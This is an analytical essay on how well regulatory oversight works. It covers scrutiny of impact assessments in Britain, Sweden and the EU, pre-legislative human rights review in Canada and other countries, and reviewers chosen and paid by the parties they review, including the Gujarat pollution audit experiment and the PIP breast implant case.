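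In June 2026, the Regulatory Policy Committee published results for 122 British assessments. Only six still had a red rating after scrutiny, so about 95% passed. But about 20% of the scorecards that set out a policy's expected effects, or about 24, were below "satisfactory". Even if all six red-rated assessments were among those, about 18 others passed with a weak scorecard. The Home Office and the Department for Business and Trade did worst, with about a third of their ratings weak or very weak. The committee gave the business department these low ratings even though that department was its sponsor.

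Sweden's results were much lower than Britain's. The Swedish Better Regulation Council judged only 41% of assessments acceptable, according to its *Annual report 2025 submitted to the ministry of Climate and Enterprise* (2026). The council hopes to improve this by seeing drafts earlier and asking to see deficient ones again. The Swedish figure probably describes assessments as they arrive, while the British figure describes them after scrutiny. Corrections made during scrutiny may therefore explain part of the gap, although the two bodies also apply different standards.

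OIRA formally returns very few drafts, and in some years none. The number of returns is a poor measure of how often it objects, because an agency can change or withdraw a draft during the review and so avoid a public letter.

### Better documents or better laws?

A department can satisfy a reviewer either by reconsidering its policy or by supplying the missing estimate and leaving the policy unchanged. In the invented carbon monoxide alarm case, an official could add the 78% compliance threshold, pass on resubmission, and still recommend the law the minister had promised.

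The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's report for 2025 checks whether second versions are better by comparing quality scores at the first submission, at the second, and when the draft circulates among Commission departments. Higher scores would show that the document had improved, but not that the Commission had changed its mind. The Board also has an interest in finding improvement, since it exists to improve these documents.

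Some national governments remain unconvinced by the assessments they see when negotiating EU laws. The Council of the EU reports that many doubted whether the benefits of a 2025 proposal on vehicle roadworthiness tests outweighed the costs, although such assessments go through the Board. A proposal on marine life in the high seas had no assessment. Several governments apparently believed that comparing the options would have changed its content, or that the Commission might then not have presented it in that form. They were guessing, but they had read the proposal closely and had no reason to favour the Board.

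Even OIRA, the strongest of the three bodies, lets poor rules through. Hahn and Tetlock found 14 major rules that were probably not worth their cost, all of a kind that OIRA reviews before publication. Some laws require a rule regardless of its cost, so OIRA could not have stopped all 14.

Supporters of scrutiny bodies argue that assessment has an effect only when somebody can refuse a bad one. Slovakia's experience fits this, since most ministries gave up the early check once it became voluntary. British reviews of existing regulations are a further test, because departments have a legal duty to review many regulations within five years but the RPC can only remind them and publish the results. *Departments are still failing to meet their legal obligations to review regulations* (Gibson, 2026) counts 40 overdue reviews, down from 47 in May. Publicity seems to work on departments that mind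 being criticised. The energy department cleared its backlog after Stephen Gibson, who chairs the RPC, challenged it to do so, but the Food Standards Agency still has six overdue reviews, the same number as in May.

### The omnibus packages

The Board can reject an impact assessment only if the Commission has written one. In 2025 the Commission presented 116 proposals under the EU's ordinary lawmaking procedure, and 38 of them, or 33%, had an impact assessment. Several proposals often shared one assessment, so there were only about 20 separate assessments. The share of proposals with an assessment was 67% in 2017 and 15% in 2024.

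Many proposals are too technical or minor to need an impact assessment, but those in the Commission's published work programmes should generally have one. Only 23 of 48 did. For another 23, the Commission issued a staff working document instead, sometimes up to three months after the proposal, and the Board does not scrutinise these documents in the same way. The Commission attributes their large number to its omnibus and simplification proposals, which it considers politically urgent.

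None of the ten omnibus packages of 2025 had an impact assessment. The digital package of November 2025 included a proposal to amend the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. Among other changes, the proposal would postpone some of the Act's duties, including assessments of high-risk AI systems.

Campaign groups had already complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, about other urgent proposals. One, from the first omnibus, cut companies' duties to check their supply chains for environmental and human rights harm. Others strengthened action against migrant smuggling or loosened the environmental conditions on farm subsidies. In her *Recommendation on the European Commission’s compliance with ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2025), the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found shortcomings that together amounted to maladministration. The Commission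 had kept poor records of its exemptions and had interpreted urgency so broadly that its leaders could call anything urgent. Its departments had less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the first omnibus. The Commission published its analysis supporting the farm subsidy changes seven months after the law had passed.

The Commission replied that its assessment rules are internal guidance that allows exemptions, and that it had enough evidence from earlier assessments and consultations. It also defended the urgency of each proposal.

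The farming proposal is its strongest case. Protests had spread across member states, some of them violent, and lawmakers passed the proposal within two months, almost unchanged. This shows that they agreed it was urgent, but it doesn't show that the changes were right.

The migrant smuggling case is much weaker. The Commission presented those proposals in November 2023, citing urgent operational needs and saying that it had little or no choice of policy. Two years later neither had become law, which would easily have left time for an assessment.

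The Commission argued that demanding duties would soon apply to companies, and that the first omnibus had to postpone and simplify them together to avoid prolonging the uncertainty. But the EU had adopted the postponement by April 2025, while Parliament did not settle its position on the other changes until November. The complainants added that the original impact assessment had supported broad duties for companies, so it could hardly be evidence for cutting them.

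The courts are unlikely to force the Commission to do more. In November 2025 the EU's General Court, ruling on Amazon's challenge to a different law, repeated that lawmakers do not need an impact assessment in every circumstance and that an assessment does not bind them.

The European Commission's *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026) promises that more proposals will be assessed and that the Board will scrutinize more of them. But only major proposals will now get a formal verdict. The Board will make recommendations on narrower or urgent ones, and in exceptional cases a commissioner can waive all the usual steps. The criteria for urgency include "political context". The Board will not review whether a claim of urgency is justified, as law professor Alberto Alemanno points out in Verfassungsblog's *Deregulating Better Regulation* (2026), so whoever makes that claim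 decides how much scrutiny the proposal gets.

Anjinho closed the cases in June 2026, but warned in the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026) that the new criteria do not sufficiently reduce the risk of urgent lawmaking becoming the norm. In an early example under the new system, the Commission wrote an impact assessment for its tax omnibus, which it had not done for its 2025 packages. But the Regulatory Scrutiny Board's overall verdict in *Impact assessment / Omnibus on taxation* (2026) was "Not qualified", which apparently means that the Board neither passed nor failed the assessment.

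### Delay and bias

Critics of scrutiny bodies have the opposite worry, that these bodies favour cutting costs or delay rules that protect the public. The best-known examples are American. A draft rule to protect workers from silica dust, which scars the lungs, spent about two and a half years at OIRA from February 2011. In September of that year OIRA sent a stricter limit on ozone, a main ingredient of smog, back to the Environmental Protection Agency, which did not adopt it until 2015. President Obama had asked for the ozone rule to be sent back, so he could probably have stopped it without OIRA. But OIRA also cleared the much tougher rule on lead in petrol, for which the agency's own analysts had made the case. These selected cases cannot show whether OIRA more often weakens rules or strengthens them.

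In Britain, the complaint about delay led the government to consider abolishing the RPC. In March 2026 a finance ministry official told lawmakers that the government was reviewing whether the committee had slowed reforms, according to *UK govt considers axing regulatory watchdog; signals no final decision* (Figueiredo, 2026). Brown and Aston (2026), who lead the charity Sense About Science and the Royal Statistical Society, objected in a letter to the prime minister that the proposed replacement, spot checks by officials after the event, would save only about £500,000 a year and could not improve a policy before ministers finalised it. That is about £6,500 for each of the 77 submissions the RPC received in 2024–25. Nobody in this dispute seems to have published a figure for the delay.

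The suspicion of bias has some basis. In its *15 Year Anniversary Review of the RPC* (2024), the Regulatory Policy Committee says it has supported government efforts to limit the cost of regulation to business. In arguing for completing overdue reviews, Gibson stresses finding rules that burden firms, although a review could equally find that a rule is too weak. Business groups were also among the RPC's defenders, according to City AM's *Business groups warn against axing ‘fundamental’ red tape watchdog*.

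A fair test of whether a scrutiny body is generally hostile to protective rules would compare how often it rejects assessments of new protections with how often it rejects assessments of cuts to existing ones. The RPC's ratings by department are only a rough substitute. The health department, many of whose rules exist to protect people, did best, with every scorecard and monitoring plan rated good or satisfactory. That is some evidence against such hostility, but it may only mean that the department has good economists.

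Political targets may have more influence than any scrutiny body. In November 2026 the British government restored the Better Regulation Executive as a separate office to oversee a 25% cut in the administrative burden on business, worth £5.6 billion a year, according to Business Quarter's *Government revives business regulation reform executive* (2026). Such a target measures the cost of complying with a rule but not the protection the rule provides.

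The Commission expects its ten omnibus packages and other simplification proposals to save businesses and public authorities at least €15 billion in recurring costs. Skipping the impact assessments made it easier to present those savings without estimating the protection lost. ClientEarth, Friends of the Earth Europe and other groups that usually want stricter rules demanded an assessment. The reform that followed also has critics among opponents of heavy regulation. EPICENTER, a network of free-market think tanks, criticizes the April changes in *Speed Over Substance* (2026).

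## Do human rights reviews of bills catch laws that courts later strike down?

Human rights review offers the best available test of detection, the step that corruption reviewers can hardly measure. Years after lawyers have cleared a bill, a court may have to decide whether the same provision breaches the same rights. If the court finds a breach that the reviewers never reported, they either missed it or noticed it and did not report it. The bodies that scrutinise impact assessments can judge how well officials have argued for a law, but nobody later rules on what the assessments missed.

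### Courts as a yardstick

Suppose courts find that 20 of a country's laws breach people's rights, and reviewers had warned about five of them. The detection rate among those laws is 25%, but it could be quite different among all laws that breach rights, because courts rule only on laws that somebody challenges. Criminal laws often come to court because defendants have lawyers and a strong reason to challenge them. A rule that wrongly denies thousands of people a small benefit may never be challenged.

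Judges also disagree and change their minds, so a lawyer who predicted the courts' view correctly in 1995 may look wrong by 2015. In Canada, politics seems to affect whether the Supreme Court examines a law at all. Dell, Gardner and Sigalet (2026), in *Parliamentary Constraints on Constitutional Review in the Supreme Court of Canada*, studied laws open to review between 1968 and 2020 and found that the court was less likely to review them when the governing party had not appointed most of the judges. It reviewed 21 federal laws in 1990, under a Conservative government and a mostly Conservative-appointed court. The number fell quickly once the Liberals took office in late 1993, although the same judges remained. A low count of struck-down laws may therefore mean that the reviewers did well, or that the judges avoided conflict with the government.

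### Canada's missing reports

Since 1985, Canada's justice minister has had to examine every government bill for inconsistency with the Charter of Rights and Freedoms and report any inconsistency to the House of Commons. The Charter is the constitutional list of rights that has let courts strike down laws since 1982.

The Federal Court's ruling in *Edgar Schmidt v. The Attorney General of Canada* (2016) describes how the justice department carries out the duty. Its lawyers advise on a policy from the start and rate the legal risk, meaning the chance of losing in court and the effect of a loss on government operations, but not harm to the public. If a plan looks plainly unlawful, they take the matter to senior officials. Once the bill is ready, its drafter sends a memo on Charter consistency to the chief legislative counsel, who certifies that the bill has been examined. Parliament learns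 only that the examination took place, and the lawyers' advice stays secret. At the time of the ruling, the department had never repeated the certification after Parliament amended a bill.

Only the minister can decide whether to report a bill, and the department has set a very high threshold for doing so. Since 1982 it has treated a bill as inconsistent with the Charter only if nobody could make a credible, good-faith argument that a court might uphold it. The argument may be that the bill does not restrict a right, or that it restricts one reasonably, which the Charter allows. In 1993 officials considered reporting any bill that was more likely than not to be inconsistent, but kept the old threshold.

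No minister has ever made a report under the 1985 duty, as Department of Justice Canada's *Relevance*, part of a 2024 evaluation, confirms.

Edgar Schmidt, a lawyer who drafted bills for the department, sued the government over the threshold. He wanted the courts to require a report whenever a bill was more likely than not to breach the Charter. Irwin Cotler, a former justice minister, wrote in HuffPost (2013) that, by Schmidt's account, a bill could pass with as little as a 5% chance of surviving in court. The government suspended Schmidt.

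Schmidt lost at every stage. The Federal Court of Appeal gave several reasons in *Schmidt v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2018). The law requires the minister to report bills that are inconsistent, not bills that are probably inconsistent. The minister advises the government, not Parliament, and a government may propose any law it can defend in court. The minister also cannot know what facts a future challenger will bring, and constitutional cases often depend on the facts. The Supreme Court of Canada refused to hear a further appeal in *Edgar Schmidt v. Attorney General of Canada* (2019).

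The Canadian Civil Liberties Association, which took part in the case, argued in *Federal Court of Appeal set a disturbingly low bar* that the threshold could explain the lack of reports. That is plausible, but a lower threshold for reporting might not have produced many reports either. The Federal Court judge who first ruled against Schmidt asked why any government would declare that its own bill violates the Charter, since this would help both the opposition and anyone who later challenged the law. In response to this problem, Cotler introduced a bill in 2013 that would have given the job to Parliament's own lawyers and had them report any provision that would probably fail in court. The bill never got past first reading.

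### What the courts found

| Canadian record | Period | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers' reports that a bill was inconsistent with the Charter | 1985–2024 | 0 |
| Supreme Court cases in which a federal law failed a rights challenge | 2006–2015 | 12 of 34 |
| Successful challenges to the Harper government's mandatory minimum sentences, in appeal courts and the Supreme Court | 2008–March 2023 | 39 of 51 |
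| Laws that the Supreme Court invalidated, federal and provincial together | 1982–2003 | 64 |

Some rows overlap, so the rows cannot be added up. The 64 laws come from historyofrights.ca's *Charter of Rights and Freedoms* and include provincial laws, which the federal minister did not have to examine.

The government gave the Federal Court the list of 34 cases as evidence that its threshold worked. Two of the 12 losses, on assisted dying and prostitution, mainly concerned offences older than the Charter, which no review of new bills could have caught. The other ten involved laws or regulations adopted after 1985. In six of them, at least one judge sided with the government at some stage, so the government had a credible argument. In the other four, the list shows no dissent and no conflicting ruling in a lower court.

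One of the four was a 2011 law that delayed parole for people already serving their sentences. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this punished them a second time. The problem was visible in the text, since the law expressly applied to people already sentenced. The defeat does not prove that the government's argument was frivolous, but a review that treats such a bill the same as a harmless one gives Parliament very little help.

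The figures on minimum sentences come from *Return to Smith* (Dell, 2023), which examines the more than fifty minimums that Stephen Harper's government introduced between 2006 and 2015. Challenges succeeded 76% of the time, which looks bad for the review. But the Supreme Court had previously struck down only one minimum sentence, in 1987, and had been deferential ever since, so a lawyer advising in 2008 could honestly have expected the new ones to survive. Some of the government's 39 losses therefore reflect a change in the courts, and challengers probably also chose the weakest provisions.

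Yet the 1987 case had already set the test that most of them failed. Judges ask whether the minimum would be grossly disproportionate for some offender they can reasonably imagine, even if the person in court deserves it. In the 2015 case that struck down a three-year minimum for possessing a loaded or easily loaded gun, the imagined offender was a licensed owner who had stored the gun in the wrong place. Reviewers can imagine such an offender as easily as judges can. So the appeal court's point that a minister cannot know future facts is good in general but weak for the laws that failed most often.

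The zero in the table reflects only what ministers told Parliament. The department's lawyers may well have spotted many of these problems and said so in confidence, but because their advice is secret, it is impossible to tell how much they noticed or how many clauses they got changed before a bill appeared.

Since December 2019 the minister has also had to publish a Charter Statement for each government bill, explaining how it might affect rights. The statements reveal some of the government's reasoning, but according to the Department of Justice Canada evaluation, they will never identify an inconsistency with the Charter, because that would require a formal report. Another part of the evaluation, *Effectiveness*, covers 45 bills from 2015 to 2023. For 64% of them, members and witnesses mentioned the statement five times or fewer in all the debates and hearings. Courts cited statements 23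 times between 2019 and 2023, mostly to describe what a new provision did.

### Countries where ministers do report

| Country | Reviewer | Effect of an adverse finding | What courts can do later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Justice minister | Report to Parliament, which has never happened | Strike the law down |
| United Kingdom | Minister in charge of the bill | Statement on the bill, which may proceed | Declare it incompatible |
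| New Zealand | Attorney-General | Report to Parliament, which may proceed | Declare it inconsistent |
| Australia | Committee of ten members of Parliament | Report to Parliament, which may proceed | Nothing under the treaties reviewed |
| Finland | Committee of members of Parliament, advised by scholars | Bill must change or win a special majority | Set aside an evident conflict |
| France | Constitutional Council | Provision cannot become law | Refer the law back to the Council |

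British guidance sets a more demanding threshold, close to the one Schmidt wanted. A minister may call a bill compatible with the European Convention on Human Rights only if the balance of argument supports that view. Still, ministers have declined to make that statement for only a handful of bills since the late 1990s, while the courts have issued a few dozen declarations of incompatibility, many of them about older laws.

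Two British cases show the review going wrong in opposite directions. In 2001 the home secretary stated that a bill allowing the indefinite detention of foreign terrorism suspects was compatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, relying on a formal exemption from the right to liberty. Three years later the country's highest court found the detention incompatible by eight votes to one. In 2002 another minister declined to call a ban on political advertising on television and radio compatible, because the European Court of Human Rights had ruled against a similar Swiss ban. The British courts upheld the British ban, and in 2013 the European court did too, by nine votes to eight. A count of struck-down laws would include the first error but miss the second, although the close vote does little to show that the minister's doubt was unreasonable.

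In New Zealand, the attorney-general must notify Parliament of any bill that appears inconsistent with the country's Bill of Rights Act. By the mid-2000s, attorneys-general had made 35 such reports, while Canada had had none. The Ministry of Justice advises on most bills and publishes its advice on those it finds consistent with the act, so outsiders can check its reasoning, which they cannot do in Canada. The ministry keeps its advice on a reported bill confidential unless the attorney-general releases it, according to the ministry's *Advice on consistency of Bills with the Bill of Rights Act*.

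The attorney-general is still a politician. Steven Price, a media lawyer, complains in *Bill of Yeah Rights* that the Labour government issued no report on its own election finance bill. He also says the attorney-general seems to have overridden officials who wanted a report on a bill about ownership of the foreshore and seabed. But he credits a later attorney-general, Christopher Finlayson, with reporting on several of his own government's bills.

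These reports often fail to change the outcome. Governments have usually passed their own bills despite a report, and many of the other reports concerned bills from individual members, most of which fail anyway. In 2010 Finlayson reported that a bill to stop all sentenced prisoners from voting was inconsistent with the right to vote, but Parliament passed it and it came into force. A court agreed with him in 2015. In 2020 Parliament gave the vote back to prisoners serving less than three years, but in 2025 another government set out to restore the full ban.

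Under a 2022 amendment in New Zealand, described in Scoop's *New Zealand Bill Of Rights (Declarations Of Inconsistency) Amendment Bill*, a minister must give Parliament the government's response within six months of learning that a senior court has declared a law inconsistent with the Bill of Rights. The law remains valid in the meantime. No one has to respond in this way to the attorney-general's report, which arrives earlier, when the text would be easier to change.

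### Australia's committee

Australia chose scrutiny in Parliament instead of enforceable rights. A national consultation recommended a human rights act in 2009, but the government rejected the proposal (Williams and Reynolds 2016, *The First Four Years of Australia’s Parliamentary Scrutiny Regime for Human Rights*). A 2011 law requires every federal bill to come with a statement on its compatibility with the main human rights treaties Australia has joined. A committee of five members from each house then checks the bill and reports on it.

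Williams and Reynolds found that the committee's reviews rarely led to changes in bills. The committee cannot hold up a bill, so Parliament may vote before the committee finishes its review, and the government loses nothing by ignoring it. The committee may have had some influence in private, but it is hard to defend a review system when most of its effects can't be seen.

In Australia, court rulings cannot show which rights breaches the parliamentary human rights committee missed. Hutchinson (2019), who worked for the committee's secretariat, points out in *The Role, Operation and Effectiveness of the Commonwealth Parliamentary Joint Committee* that Australia has no national bill of rights and has not made many of its treaty obligations part of domestic law. A law that breaches those obligations is therefore usually valid. The Human Rights Law Centre, an advocacy group, wants the committee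 to be able to start its own investigations. It also wants Parliament to have the power, by default, to reject regulations that affect human rights, which would give some of the committee's objections a practical effect.

### Reviews that can stop a bill

Finland also gives the task to members of parliament, but its Constitutional Law Committee has far more authority. The committee consults constitutional scholars and usually follows their advice, and by convention the rest of parliament accepts its conclusions. In 2017 it objected to central parts of the government's health care reform, including a duty to move public services into companies. The government rewrote the plan but ran out of time to pass it and resigned in 2019.

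Finnish courts may set aside a provision that is in evident conflict with the constitution, and they have done so only a few times since gaining that power in 2000. This is weaker evidence that the committee catches unconstitutional provisions than it seems, because if the committee has approved a provision, judges will normally conclude that any conflict cannot be evident. Court rulings are therefore not a fully independent test of the committee's reviews.

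Parliament can still pass an unconstitutional law if enough members vote for it. In 2024 the Finnish government proposed letting border guards turn away asylum seekers whom a foreign state had sent to the border. The committee treated the bill as an exception to the constitution, so it needed five-sixths of the votes to pass without waiting for an election. It got 167 votes to 31, just above the threshold. The five-sixths requirement would stop most laws that only a governing coalition wants, but it offers little protection to people whom nearly every party is willing to exclude.

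France's Constitutional Council has the strongest veto in the table. The president, the prime minister, the head of either chamber, or 60 members of one chamber can send it a law that parliament has passed but the president has not yet signed. Any provision the Council finds unconstitutional cannot take effect. In January 2024 it removed all or part of 35 of the 86 articles in an immigration law, but 32 of them were removed on procedural grounds, for having too little connection with the original bill, rather than for violating rights.

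The immigration case also shows a drawback of strong review. Lawmakers can promise voters a harsh provision and leave the Council to remove it. The interior minister had told senators that some of the measures were plainly unconstitutional, but the government accepted the text to win votes from the right. Such a provision takes effect if nobody refers the law to the Council or the Council finds no fault with it.

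Since 2010, people in French court cases have been able to challenge laws already in force, so some of the Council's own misses are now on record. In July 2010 it struck down rules on police custody that it had largely cleared in 1993, explaining that custody had since become far more common, with more than 790,000 cases in 2009. Even a careful reviewer with a veto could hardly have foreseen that increase from the text of the law. The Canadian judge in Schmidt's case had observed that none of the countries he compared had very strong review both before and after a law passes. France, which he did not include, comes close to having both, and it still needed the later review to strike down the custody rules.

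### Racial impact statements

Some American states do a narrower review, estimating how criminal justice bills would affect minorities. Iowa, which then had one of the country's widest gaps between Black and white imprisonment rates, introduced these minority impact statements in 2008. Legislative staff prepare one when a bill would change crimes, sentences, parole or probation. Legislators can pass the bill whatever the estimate.

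The Associated Press counted 61 bills with statements in the law's first years.

| Staff estimate | Bills | Became law | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could affect minorities disproportionately | 26 | 6 | 23% |
| No effect, or a smaller disparity | 35 | 14 | 40% |

If the flagged bills had passed at the same rate as the others, about ten would have become law instead of six. The statements might have stopped four bills, but with so few bills a gap of this size could easily be due to chance. Some legislators may also have voted no because of the budget, since bills that widen the disparity tend to lengthen sentences, which is expensive, and the estimate usually reached legislators alongside a forecast of prison costs.

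Later court rulings are little help in testing the estimates, because American courts rarely strike down a sentencing law for falling more heavily on one race unless someone proves that lawmakers intended it. Prison records could test the estimates directly. For each of the 20 bills that passed, including the 14 that staff expected to do no harm, staff could compare the racial make-up they predicted with that of the people sentenced under it.

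## What happens when the reviewed party chooses and pays the reviewer?

Officials who review a bill may want to please a minister, but the minister does not pay them for the review and cannot hire a rival for the next one. By contrast, a company that wants to open a mine or sell a medical device usually hires the consultant or certifier whose report it needs, and a reviewer who finds too many problems may lose the client. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from environmental rules.

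### Environmental impact assessment

An environmental impact assessment (EIA) is a study of how a proposed project, such as a dam or a quarry, would affect its surroundings. It is done before an authority decides whether to allow the project. The United States introduced EIAs in a 1969 law, and most countries now have a version.

The authority first decides whether the project is large or risky enough to need an assessment, and which effects the study should cover. A team then surveys the site as it is, predicts what the project would change and proposes ways to limit the damage. It puts this in a written statement that the public can comment on. The authority then refuses permission or grants it, often with conditions. Ideally, someone monitors the finished project to see whether the predictions came true.

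In Britain and many other countries, the developer is responsible for the statement and normally pays consultants to write it. An Indian environment minister complained of the same arrangement: "The person who is putting up the project will be preparing the report" (quoted in Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). The authority can question a statement, but it seldom has its own survey of the site to compare it with.

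### Do the predictions come true?

In the 1980s, American researchers compared 239 forecasts from 29 environmental impact statements with what had happened. They found that few forecasts were plainly wrong and even fewer impacts were unforeseen. But only 30% of the impacts were clearly close to the forecast, and the researchers rated almost as many accurate mainly because the forecasts were so vague. Ralf Buckley's 1991 audit of Australian statements covered only testable numerical predictions. Their average accuracy was 44%, and it was lower where the damage was worse than predicted.

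Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000), in *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, examined 865 predictions from 28 British projects. They could test only 488 of them (56%). Of those, 383 (79%) were accurate or nearly so and 105 were inaccurate. The share of all 865 predictions that were accurate or nearly so could therefore be anywhere from 44%, if every untested prediction was wrong, to 88%, if every one was right.

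Predictions are hard to check partly because records are missing. *Environmental auditing*, a study of artificial waterways in Western Australia, reported encouraging results for the predictions that could be tested, but many could not be because nobody had collected the monitoring data. Vague writing also makes predictions hard to check, which suits the client. If a consultant writes that noise will be "minor", nobody can easily prove the consultant wrong or hold the developer to the prediction.

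Developers also have a reason to exaggerate the benefits. *Years late and millions short* (Collard, Dempsey and colleagues, 2023) compared the predicted and actual economic benefits of coal mines in British Columbia and found that the benefits generally came later and were smaller than predicted. Authorities often decide that such benefits outweigh the environmental damage, but they rarely check whether the benefits arrived.

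None of this proves that consultants bias their findings to suit clients. EIANZ's *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, from a professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, acknowledges bias among practitioners but notes that they overestimate impacts as well as underestimate them. Even an independent assessor would find ecosystems hard to predict. Researchers can also check predictions only for projects that went ahead. If authorities favour projects with mild predicted impacts, they will tend to approve those whose impacts were underestimated by chance, so approved projects will, on average, do more damage than predicted even if every assessor was honest.

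An inaccurate environmental impact statement can still be useful. In six Western Australian projects, developers dealt with many problems that the statements had predicted badly or missed, apparently because the process had drawn attention to the important issues. Even so, Bond, Retief and colleagues (2024), in *What would environmental impact assessment look like if we started from scratch*, concede that after more than five decades EIA has not convinced sceptics that it is worth the money.

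### The Gujarat experiment

An experiment that isolates the effect of client payment has to change who pays the reviewer and nothing else. Duflo and her colleagues came close to this in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state's more polluting plants have had to submit a yearly audit to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each plant chooses and pays its own auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports the readings.

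The court that created the scheme foresaw the conflict of interest. Audit teams need a new certificate every two years, an audit firm may not audit the same plant more than three years running, and the regulator can bar auditors who file false reports. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. The prices supported this. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so an auditor who took every sample at the average price would have lost about 16,000 rupees.

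Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly assigned half of 633 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to a new system. They then removed the plants that turned out not to need an audit, applying the same criteria to both groups. That left 473 plants, 233 under the new system and 240 under the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers picked each plant's auditor at random. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the cost of the work and leave a small profit. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks, measuring the same pollutants at the same places without warning the plant. In the second year, the researchers also tied the fee to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter received 40,000, and the least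 accurate quarter received 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, where the auditors did not expect it. The table shows the share of all readings within the legal limit, calculated from the study's estimates.

| | Auditors' reports | Repeat checks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | About 85% | 56% | 29 points |
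| New system | About 67% | About 62% | 5 points |

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Auditors under the old system mostly reported readings just under the limit, which would attract little attention. For dust and smoke, 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% in the repeat checks. Under the new system, the share of auditors' readings in that range dropped to 39%, still well above the 14% in the repeat checks, so some auditors were probably still inventing numbers.

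Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at plants the researchers had assigned to them than at plants under the old system. The new system had therefore not simply attracted more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The standard deviation, which measures how widely readings vary, was large here. For one common measure of organic waste in water, it was 203 milligrams per litre at plants that sent their wastewater on without further treatment, compared with a limit of 30. The fall was mostly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

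A few very dirty plants in the old-system group account for part of the result. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11. They had reason to think the extreme readings were genuine, because the same plants had long records of violations, but the smaller figure is a sensible lower estimate. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. Most of the improvement came from plants that started far above the limit and were still above it afterwards.

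### Which part of the reform worked?

The researchers introduced the parts of the new system together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. The 473 plants were too few to test the parts separately.

There is weaker evidence on the separate effects of two parts of the new system, the accuracy bonus and the repeat checks. When the bonus began at the start of the year, reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, interrupting a steady fall. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful, although something else could have changed at the same time. The repeat checks also seem to have mattered. At plants under the old system, auditors reported more accurately if one of their other plants had recently had a repeat check, perhaps because they now realised that any plant could be checked.

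No comparable evidence exists for random assignment or central payment, the two parts that bear most directly on the conflict of interest. Duflo and colleagues argue that no part would do much alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with checks. If nobody checked, an auditor could keep the higher fee and make up the readings, or take a side payment from the plant. This is plausible economic reasoning rather than a finding. A government that copied only the central fund should not expect an 80% fall in false reports.

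The reform cost $1,300 per plant, and the researchers tentatively put its benefits at $7,300 per plant. The reform did not get more plants to submit audits. In each of the two years, about 30% of plants under the new system submitted no report, about the same share as in the year before the experiment. The study lasted only two years, and the researchers acknowledge that the colleges might eventually start colluding with the auditors.

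### The PIP breast implants

Product certification can fail even if nobody has shown that the certifier slanted its findings. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with a cheap silicone gel not authorised for medical use. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries received them, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (2015).

European law required medical devices to have a certificate from a notified body, a private organisation that a government authorises to check them. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which made silicone implants, chose the German firm TÜV Rheinland. In December 2011 the French health minister asked for an official account of how the fraud had gone unnoticed, and the French medicines agency, ANSM, produced *Situation update of the controls regarding the Poly Implant Prothèse company* (2020). According to the update,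 state inspectors visited PIP in June 2001, soon after its implants went on sale, and found many irregularities. They accepted the company's answers and did not return until March 2010. In between, TÜV Rheinland carried out the regular checks but did not send its annual reports to the agency.

The warnings came from outside the certification system. Doctors filed 8 reports of problems in 2007, 34 in 2008 and 41 in 2009. One surgeon wrote to the agency repeatedly and got no reply. A tip-off and the surgeon's warnings finally led the agency to summon the company. The company's inconsistent answers prompted the inspection that uncovered the fraud, and the agency suspended the implants within two weeks.

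A French appeal court cleared TÜV Rheinland of fault in 2015. According to Team-NB (2015), an association of notified bodies, the court reasoned that PIP used the approved gel during audits, hid barrels of the unapproved gel, falsified its accounts and told staff what to do, and that the certifier had no right to search the premises. TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) reports that German courts dismissed claims against the firm in more than 240 decisions. But its *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) acknowledges that French appeal courts reached very different conclusions in 2021. Most of these rulings concern whether the certifier did what the rules required, and leave open whether the rules required enough.

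According to ANSM's account, even a surprise inspection might have failed because the fraud was so elaborate. I would treat this with some caution, because the minister had asked the health directorate and the agency itself to examine their own controls, and both had an obvious interest in finding that nobody could have caught PIP. PIP also needed to have the approved gel in use when auditors came, which would have been much harder without knowing when they were coming. However, the inspectors who caught the fraud in 2010 already had good reason to be suspicious.

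The same account recommends surprise inspections, every year for the riskiest devices, and comparing the raw materials a company buys with the products it makes. The comparison would expose a maker that sells 10,000 implants but has bought enough approved gel for only 2,000, unless it had also forged the invoices. Manufacturers would still choose and pay their certifiers under these recommendations.

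Being paid by the company it reviewed may have made TÜV Rheinland less curious, but the record does not establish this. The state inspectors of 2001 had no client, and they were also satisfied too easily. The implants did harm, but less than many women feared. According to RAPS's *Investigation clears faulty implants*, a British review found that PIP implants ruptured up to twice as often as similar ones but posed no long-term threat to health.

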